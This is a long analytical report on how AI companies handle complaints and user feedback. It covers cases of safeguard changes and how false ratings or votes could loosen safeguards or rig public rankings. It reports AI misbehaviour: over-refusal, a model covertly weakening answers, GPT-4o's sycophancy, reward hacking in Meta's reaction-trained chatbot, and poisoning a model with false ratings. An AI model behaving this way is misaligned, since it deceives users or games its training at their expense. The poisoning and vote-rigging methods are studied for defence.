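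Meta measures the prevalence of harmful posts against its current rules, so a hostile post about immigrants that it removed in 2024 and permits in 2025 no longer counts as harmful. A company could therefore lower its measured prevalence by prohibiting less. To measure the effect of a looser policy, it would need to judge posts from before and after the change by the same standard.

Measuring the policy's effect would also require a comparison group. Meta could have kept the old settings for a random share of posts and compared the results, which would have separated that effect from those of wars, elections and other events. An AI company can do the same by leaving a safeguard unchanged for a random share of its users. Without such a comparison, a company can tell from before-and-after figures that something got better or worse, but usually not why.

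### Official complaints to AI companies

By 2025 American officials were making similar complaints about AI. In February the FTC asked the public how technology platforms had restricted them because of what they said or whom they associated with, and called the subject "tech censorship". Such a request can reveal individual abuses but not how common they are, because people with no complaint have no reason to reply. An open comment process also doesn't keep out invented complainants, as the fake comments on net neutrality showed. Real people describing real suspensions could mislead officials too if they were wrong about the cause.

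In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He objected that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Press reports at the time said that Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, had declined to give a ranking. If so, Bailey accused Microsoft of something its product hadn't done, an error his staff could have caught. His letter still wouldn't be part of a fabricated campaign, because he was a real official acting openly.

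Even an accurate complaint of this kind would be hard to resolve, because there is no agreed ranking to judge an answer against. A company's safest response might be to make its chatbot decline such questions. Pressure over political bias can therefore lead to more refusals, although the people applying it usually say they oppose censorship.

Later that month President Trump signed an order on "woke" AI, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. One of its examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. That complaint was well founded, because Google had apologised for such images in 2024 and paused the feature. Another example, a complaint about unequal refusals, was a model that would celebrate the achievements of some races but refused to do so for white people.

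The order applied only to government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and to the public may prefer to change it for everyone. This kind of political pressure is backed by real spending, which invented customers can't offer. The order did not call for weaker protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons. Users demanded political changes too, and xAI changed Grok after their complaints.

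Other officials wanted stricter safeguards. In a joint letter to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies, a bipartisan group of state Attorneys General (2025) warned about chatbots that flatter users, encourage delusions or behave sexually towards children. They cited several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers, and asked for 16 changes. These included testing for safety before release, allowing independent audits and separating decisions about revenue from decisions about safety. An earlier letter, in August 2025, had 44 signatories.

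The attorneys general also had problems with evidence. They linked chatbots to the deaths mainly through news reports and lawsuits, which can't by themselves establish what caused a death. Eight of their ten examples of harmful conversations with children came from one report by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. They said many of their offices had received similar complaints but gave no numbers. Still, the cases described specific conversations, and in a lawsuit a court can order a company to produce its records of them.

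Complaints like these are one of the few ways a company hears about false negatives, since parents have a reason to report a chatbot that harmed their child. A company that counts complaints will therefore learn more about failures that hurt its users than about those that hurt people who don't use its product.

The two sets of demands don't always conflict, since a chatbot could be more careful with children and still answer adults' political questions. But both sets of officials could threaten legal action or withhold business, and a company might give in to either without deciding who was right. The attorneys general also asked companies to publish statistics on complaints about flattery. If companies publish the totals without checking the complaints behind them, anyone who wants a stricter or looser safeguard can inflate the official numbers.

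## How AI companies have responded to complaints

AI companies have also changed their products after complaints from users and researchers. The best-known cases show which complaints companies answer, how quickly they act and how much they check first. They can't show how a company would treat invented critics, because many of the critics were real people writing under their own names.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

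Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's safeguards and test results. Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Users would get no notice of this, although they were told when Fable's other safeguards blocked a request about biology or cyberattacks and a less capable model took over. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic.

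Critics found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) names several. Nathan Lambert, a researcher of openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify monopoly. Safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also objected, as did Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead one of the company's research projects.

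Within about two days Anthropic had apologised. It kept the limit but said it would make it visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice each time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but would have preferred no restriction at all.

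Willison also quotes Anthropic's reason for originally hiding the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so the company needs more time to make it robust. It can release a hidden one sooner and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the change. Making the limit visible gave the critics the openness they wanted, but it probably caused problems for some users with harmless requests.

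Anthropic didn't need to check whether this complaint was true, because the critics were quoting its own document. The number of critics hardly mattered either, since a thousand fake accounts repeating the point would have added no evidence. Ordinary users could not have made the complaint from experience, because they would have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for an ordinary bad one. Now that the limit is visible, Anthropic will probably hear more complaints about it even if it blocks exactly the same requests, so a rise in complaints doesn't always mean that a safeguard has become stricter.

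The company also had business reasons to end the argument. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and AI researchers and developers are among its customers. It might have given in to them even if it had thought they were wrong.

### The biology classifier

At launch, Fable 5's safety classifier also blocked almost every request about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons. The company's tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and dangerous and beneficial work in biology can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. A skilled attacker could describe a weapon project as research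 of this kind.

Anthropic released the model with a very broad classifier and accepted that many biologists would be frustrated. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users in other fields therefore got the model sooner.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocks became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. About two months after the launch, Anthropic released a new version of the classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it allows and blocks, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Staff then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still generally catch harmful requests and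 research that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework should now get an answer from Fable far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

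Anthropic did not publish a figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show this, because harmful requests are so rare that they barely affect the total. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 harmless biology requests and all ten harmful ones, and the new one blocks 1,500 harmless requests. Fallbacks drop by about 85% whether the new classifier catches nine of the harmful requests or only five. Outsiders have measured how often Fable falls back, but their measurements don't show how many harmful requests it misses either.

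Anthropic describes two improvements with different risks. It says its classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which needn't let more harmful requests through. It also says it has reduced its safety margin, so it blocks fewer very likely harmless requests as a precaution. This leaves less room for the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic may have measured the effect and kept the result private, since a published miss rate could help an attacker judge how often to try.

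Complaints probably didn't start this change. On launch day, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first and that staff were already working on improvements. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The complaints may have made the work more urgent or shown staff which harmless uses to describe in the rules, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

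### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had no such plan when it restored an old model in August 2025. On August 7 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some users had built their work around the old model. Others felt they had lost a companion. One of them wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. He later called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

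The protest spread on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from August 6 to 14. About 13% described relying on the model for practical tasks, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it.

Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The figures are compatible with that, but Lai acknowledges that they can't show cause and effect. An angry person may simply be more likely to write both "forced" and "my rights".

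The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Lai did not exclude automated ones. The study therefore doesn't show how many independent people took part, which wasn't its purpose. Counting each post as a separate person would overestimate the number of protesters almost fourfold, and by more if some accounts were automated. OpenAI had better information because it could see how many customers had used GPT-4o and how many were cancelling.

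In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, although a petition to keep it had more than 20,000 signatures. This time the company gave notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because by then only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users. It is also several hundred thousand people, many more than signed the petition.

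Usage is still harder to fake than a petition. Each invented fan of GPT-4o would have needed a paid subscription, so a campaign large enough to change the percentage would have been expensive. But usage measures only popularity, and people can be strongly attached to a product that isn't good for them. OpenAI had made GPT-4o excessively flattering in an April 2025 update.

Because of the protest, users kept access to GPT-4o for another six months. OpenAI could grant this easily because it still had the model and only needed to offer it again. It also did not have to decide whether GPT-4o was better than GPT-5, since customers could use either.

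### ChatGPT's restrictions on adults

In October 2025, Altman promised a larger concession. He wrote that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, he said the company would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The plans included erotica for verified adults from December. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman replied to critics of the announcement that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

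OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Engineers found that a model trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, and had trouble filtering these descriptions out. Some investors saw little profit in a product that could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

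The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's advisory board on well-being also opposed the plan, unanimously. OpenAI intended to estimate users' ages automatically, but its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. According to The Decoder, 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that error rate the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

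ChatGPT's adult content option still had no launch date in September 2026 (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). OpenAI had meanwhile become stricter with younger users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version for everyone the company detects as under 18, in which the chatbot avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

OpenAI publicly accepted a complaint about overcaution and then failed to act on much of it. Only a few people stopped the adult mode, but OpenAI knew who they were, and they could point to test results or withhold money. An outside campaign that won a promise from a chief executive would still have to overcome opposition from people like these. That protection is weaker for small adjustments, because advisers and investors may never hear about them.

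#### Fewer refusals

In the same month that it shelved the adult mode, OpenAI did make ChatGPT less cautious in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) introduced a new version of the chatbot's most-used model. Users had told the company that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy. In OpenAI's example, a user wants help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. The older model's reply began with a disclaimer that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, and only then offered some physics. The newer model's reply included questions about the bow and arrow and started the calculation.

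OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model was worse than both of its predecessors at avoiding prohibited sexual content, and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. It also scored slightly lower on a test of conversations about health, at 54.1% compared with 55.4%. OpenAI builds its tests of prohibited content from difficult conversations, so the results don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm in a trial with real users, and ChatGPT has separate safeguards for sexual content.

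Fewer refusals may have caused these setbacks, but the two models also differed in other ways. OpenAI published results for harmful answers but not how much refusals had fallen, while Anthropic published the fall in biology fallbacks but no figure for harmful requests that got through. Outsiders would need both numbers to tell whether a company had improved a safeguard or weakened it.

### Grok and its owner

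Elon Musk owns both the social network X and xAI, whose chatbot Grok publicly answers questions on X. Users who dislike an answer can complain to him directly. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WUSF (2025), a public radio station, reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok then changed its answer to low fertility rates, one of Musk's frequent concerns.

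Musk had already complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to Fortune (2025), xAI then changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, so that Grok would assume some information from the media was biased.

The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports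 that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

The reporters asked the same questions with different instructions, so they could show fairly convincingly that the instructions affected the answers. This test could not show that complaints had affected the instructions. The best evidence for that is that Musk publicly promised to change a particular answer, and it then changed. The mixed results suggest that he had limited control over the outcome. A short instruction is quick to write, but the model may apply it to subjects that nobody complained about.

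Grok published antisemitic posts in the same week as the July changes. PolitiFact reports that Musk blamed the chatbot for being "too compliant to user prompts". The timing alone doesn't prove that the new instructions caused the posts, but a company has little time to test changes it makes overnight.

These complaints were about political opinions, not protection against weapons or cyberattacks. They matter here because one man could order the change and already agreed with the people asking for it. Lasse Collin, the sole maintainer of xz Utils, was in a similar position when the emails urged him to share control.

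### Google's silence about Gemini's filters

Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the complaints about Gemini's filters in August and September 2026. The AI Downside, the unsigned blog that reported the fall in the app's rating, traces the problems to an update released around August 26. In its release notes, Google mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". On the company's forums, users said the app now blocked fiction that mentioned blood or injury. One said the app had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

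Another user posted the results of 26 tests and argued that the filters also let explicit images through. If so, the filters were making both kinds of error, and just loosening them would have been the wrong remedy. But these are one person's tests, and the blog dates the post to August 9 in one place and to September 9, the day after the blog's article, in another.

Google may have adjusted the filters without announcing it. It can answer a complaint quickly. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a developer wrote on November 28, 2026 that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Elon Musk and Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, joined the discussion, and other developers began to wonder whether they could lose their email and photos by using Gemini.

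By the next evening, Google had called the ban "a mistake on our part". It blamed a system meant to stop people hijacking accounts and said the ban had nothing to do with AI. It also promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. If Google's explanation is accurate, the developer was right that the ban was wrong, but those who suspected that his use of AI had caused it were mistaken.

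Famous supporters may have hurried Google, but the complaint was also much easier to check because it concerned one account, which staff could look up. To answer the Gemini users, staff would have had to collect examples from many conversations and decide how much violence a story may contain. So the contrast doesn't prove that Google listens only to prominent people.

### Complaints that Claude Code had become worse

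Companies can also be too slow to believe a true complaint. In 2025 and again in 2026, users said Anthropic's models had become worse, especially in its coding tool, Claude Code. The complaints were about the quality of answers, not about safeguards. Both times, Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, and it confirmed that much of what users had noticed was real.

#### Three bugs in 2025

The first reports came in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says staff found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Staff opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent, and found three separate bugs.

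Starting on August 5, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on August 29 made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third sometimes excluded the most probable next word when a model was generating text.

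Each bug affected different users at different times, so the complaints contradicted one another. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place by September 12.

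Engineers could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change on that model anyway. They could do this because the older method had few drawbacks. Reversing a safeguard without reproducing the reported problem would be riskier.

#### Three changes in 2026

The second wave had more prominent critics. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis posted under the name of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The analysis found that from late February, Claude read less code before editing it, made more mistakes and needed more correction. Laurenzo called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, reported similar problems.

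Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the analysis probably misread some of the data. Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning, he explained, which could look like a reduction in the reasoning itself. But on April 23 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Began | Ended | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
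| **Claude spent less effort on each task by default** | March 4 | April 7 | Users had complained of long waits |
| **A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning** | March 26 | April 10 | Staff wanted old sessions to resume faster |
| **An instruction told Claude to write less** | April 16 | April 20 | A new model was too wordy |

Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, although its own staff used Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, and many employees were using a different version from customers. The company had also tested the instruction to write less for several weeks without noticing any harm. Only a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in one measure. A company could therefore be wrong to dismiss a complaint because it can't reproduce the fault, especially if it hasn't tested the same version under the same conditions.

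Users were less reliable about the reasons. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power, and some competitors encouraged the idea. Anthropic denied it, and neither of its reviews supports it, though a company reviewing itself has an obvious motive to leave out evidence of this. Anthropic did choose to lower the default effort, which saved computing power as well as time. The competitors' involvement didn't make the original complaints false.

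The reviews don't explain everything, either. Laurenzo's analysis dates the start of the decline to late February, but the first of the three changes came on March 4. Her data may have been misleading, as Cherny thought, or there may have been another cause, such as a change in early February that let the model adjust how much it reasoned about each task.

The lower effort setting is the best example in this group of a company misled by honest feedback. Some users complained that Claude took too long, so Anthropic made it faster for everyone. Users who were happy with the slower, more careful answers said nothing until after the change, when they began to complain. The same could happen if a company weakened a safeguard in response to complaints, except that the people it protects might never complain.

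Anthropic thanked users, especially those who had sent reports through the product or posted specific examples that staff could reproduce. The company could tell from the general anger on social media that something might be wrong, but not what the problem was.

### What caused the changes

| Case | Who complained | Evidence they offered | Time to the first change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
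| **Fable 5's hidden limit** | Named researchers and policy experts | Anthropic's own document | About two days | The limit became visible but stayed |
| **Fable 5 and biology** | Users | Examples of harmless requests it blocked | Two months | 85% fewer fallbacks, with professional research still blocked |
| **Removal of GPT-4o** | Users on Reddit and X | Personal accounts | Three days | The model returned for six months |
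| **ChatGPT's refusals** | Users | Not published | Unknown | Fewer refusals, but no adult mode |
| **Grok's politics** | Musk and other X users | Answers they disliked | Possibly overnight | Many answers moved right, then partly back |
| **Gemini's filters** | Mostly anonymous users | Examples on forums | No known change | No known public reply |
| **Claude's quality, 2025** | Users | Scattered examples | About a month | Anthropic fixed three bugs |
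| **Claude Code, 2026** | Named engineers and other users | A detailed analysis and reproducible examples | About five weeks | Anthropic reversed two changes and fixed a bug |

The companies generally responded fastest when they only had to make a decision, such as restoring a model, showing a notice or editing an instruction. They took weeks when they had to find a fault or retrain a classifier. A quick response was therefore a poor sign that a complaint had good evidence. Laurenzo's analysis was among the most detailed complaints in these cases, yet Anthropic took more than a month to make the easy change of restoring the old effort setting.

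Real and prominent critics can evidently get a response. Their prominence may have helped, but how much is harder to judge because journalists mostly cover disputes that involve well-known people or end in an apology. If a company quietly adjusted a filter after fifty support tickets, the public wouldn't know. We also don't know how often companies ignored similar complaints.

None of these cases had a comparison group, so we can't know what the company would have done without the complaints. Anthropic was already working on its biology classifier. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be more pleasant to use than its rivals, regardless of complaints about its tone. Paying customers were upset about GPT-4o and Claude Code, so revenue was also at stake.

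The main remaining evidence that complaints caused these changes is the companies' own explanations. They warrant some caution, because crediting customers is good publicity and a company may cite feedback for a change it had already decided to make. Anthropic's statement that complaints about long waits led it to lower Claude's effort is easier to believe, because the company was explaining a mistake.

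## Experiments and incidents with misleading feedback data

In most of those cases, someone at the company knew about the complaints and decided what to do. User ratings can change a model without any such decision, because a company can train its next model on a huge number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings even if no employee reads them.

### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, an automated system scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, each with its own weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists things the company considers, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

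Users rate only a small fraction of answers, so a company can train a second system, called a reward model, to predict how they would rate the rest. The table shows what typically happens after a user gives a refusal a thumbs-down, though the details vary by company.

| Step | What happens | Where people may check |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | The company stores the rating with the conversation | Often nowhere |
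| **Selection** | Software removes some conversations and samples from the others | Staff may read a small sample |
| **Reward model** | The reward model learns that users tend to dislike refusals like this one | Staff can test the finished reward model, but not every rating behind it |
| **Training** | The chatbot learns to give fewer answers of that kind | Nowhere, unless staff stop the process to look |
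| **Testing and release** | The company tries the new model, often on a small share of users | Experts test it, and managers decide whether to release it |

A company can't tell from a thumbs-down whether the user objected to the refusal itself, its tone or a factual mistake, and it rarely asks. In *Constraining Participation*, a 2024 survey of ChatGPT users, 76% of 526 respondents had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written comments. Only 11% of those who wrote comments reported any follow-up from OpenAI.

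The weight that training gives to user ratings limits how much harm false ratings can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training adds a safety score weighted 0.8 to a predicted user rating weighted 0.2. For a plainly dangerous request, a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and a harmful answer scores 0.2. Even if false ratings pushed the predicted rating to 0 for the refusal and 1 for the harmful answer, the refusal would still have the higher total, 0.72 to 0.36. But if the request is borderline and the safety scores are 0.6 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, the same ratings would give the answer the higher total, 0.60 to 0.48. With equal weights, the answer would have the higher total in both cases.

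Real training is more complicated, because a model applies what it learns from one request to others. Training can also magnify mistakes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that training can systematically favour the answers a reward model overrates, so the reward model's errors don't average out.

Ratings mainly affect refusals that come from the chatbot's own training. A separate safety classifier, such as Anthropic's for biology, need not be trained on ratings.

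### The flattering GPT-4o update

Ratings can mislead a company even when every user is honest. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, it said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The other changes included better use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI didn't estimate how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

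Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test specifically for flattery, and its other tests looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Managers chose these results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

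The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, among other measures, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. Similarly, if a fabricated campaign used false accounts to give every refusal a thumbs-down, a version that refused less would look better in both training and the A/B test.

OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. In a statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later statement, it promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Neither statement mentions a filter for false ratings, and such a filter would not have prevented this problem.

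Ratings that weakened a safeguard against weapons or cyberattacks would face more obstacles than ratings that encouraged flattery. OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users and did not cover flattery.

### Meta's experiments with live reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction from users. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. The researchers trained the model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with a Love reaction.

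The reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. The researchers tried to remove the examples responsible with a small safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They kept hostile users' data in the training set and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. Honest users' reactions to refusals were already pushing the model towards refusing less, and a fabricated campaign would only have to increase that pressure.

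Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on Love varied.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| **0.1** | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| **0.3** | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model said goodbye more often because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye in reply after reply. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted. The safety score fell too, by a similar amount in both versions trained on Love. That score came from another reward model, so it doesn't show how many more harmful answers real users received.

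Positive feedback can also reward a safeguard's failure. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its rules. A company that trained on this feedback without checking it would teach the model to break its rules again.

A later Meta project gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot was being polite at the end of a conversation, but seldom when it asked a useful question early on. The team used these predictions only to help rank candidate answers for training, and relied mainly on trained annotators'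 preferences.

The annotators also recorded whether each answer was a false refusal. Over the project, false refusals on user traffic fell from more than 20% to less than 5%, as judged by another AI model. Meta therefore reduced overcaution without letting raw ratings decide which refusals were wrong. But the figure doesn't show whether the model also answered more harmful requests. A model for social chat also gets fewer requests about laboratory methods than a general assistant does.

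Using annotators didn't remove the risk of reward hacking. A reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. When users tried version 12, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. Comparing the two kinds of traffic might also expose false ratings, since outsiders can't easily influence a company's internal test conversations.

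### False votes in public rankings

No published experiment appears to have tested whether false ratings can loosen a commercial chatbot's safeguards. There is better evidence about Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a score *Q* that best fits all the votes, using the formula

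P(model *i* beats model *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ)/*s*))

where *s* sets the scale. When two models have almost the same score, a small number of votes can reverse their order.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who could usually tell which model had written an answer. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 false votes. The attacker had to wait for the right model to appear before voting, so raising the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 prompts for 3,127 votes. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the simulation by four places took about 24,000 prompts for 381 votes.

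*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes another simulation, which added false votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places with the best methods and about four with a simpler one. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place. Under more realistic conditions, with 25 models and far fewer past votes, the best methods gained three to five places on average. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so their vote totals correspond to Huang and colleagues' prompt totals.

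Both teams tested defences. Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = (*N*/*m*, rounded up) × price of an account + *N* × cost per action + preparation

where *N* is the number of actions needed and *m* is the number the site allows per account. Without defences, they put the total at about $440, almost all of it for preparation. Suppose the site allowed 100 actions per account and each account cost $2. The attack that needed 206,000 prompts would then require 2,060 accounts, adding $4,120. A limit on each account does little if new accounts are free, so the site needs a login requirement as well.

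Huang and colleagues also compared each user's votes with the normal pattern. This exposed careless attackers but not those who imitated ordinary voters. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores made imitation harder but also made the ranking less accurate. In Min and colleagues' tests, suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the simplest attack's gain. Discarding votes that contradicted past results was less effective, and the best attacks still gained six or seven places.

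An AI company should be careful with a filter that discards surprising feedback. When a bug makes a good model worse, as happened to Claude in 2025, honest ratings will also contradict past results.

These were simulations, and Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already had some protection against bots and was adding more. The site has also grown, and by May 2025, when it was called LMArena, it reported more than 3 million votes. But Arena's rules, now titled *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow a new model to enter the ranking with as few as 1,000 votes, so the site's size protects established models better than new ones.

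Changing a ranking is also much easier than loosening a safeguard. Every accepted vote counts directly towards the ranking, and the attacker only has to move a model past a close rival. In training, a false rating competes with safety rewards, and the resulting model still has to pass the company's tests. A false ranking could affect safeguards indirectly if a company took a low position as proof that its model refused too much.

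### False ratings in training

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with no special access could change a model's behaviour just by using it and rating its answers. They trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, including 200 false ones that promoted an invented fact. The model chose the invented fact in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

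The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It did not repeat the invented facts until the researchers used far more false ratings. With 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it repeated them in 16% of answers. A different training method also produced a much smaller effect, even in multiple-choice questions.

Two other results are more worrying for a company. In a test with false financial news, 100 false ratings had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones, so a large number of honest ratings may dilute false ones less than expected. False ratings also changed open-ended answers more easily when the ratings favoured something the model could already do, such as writing insecure code. Answering a question it would normally refuse may be more like using an existing ability than learning an invented fact.

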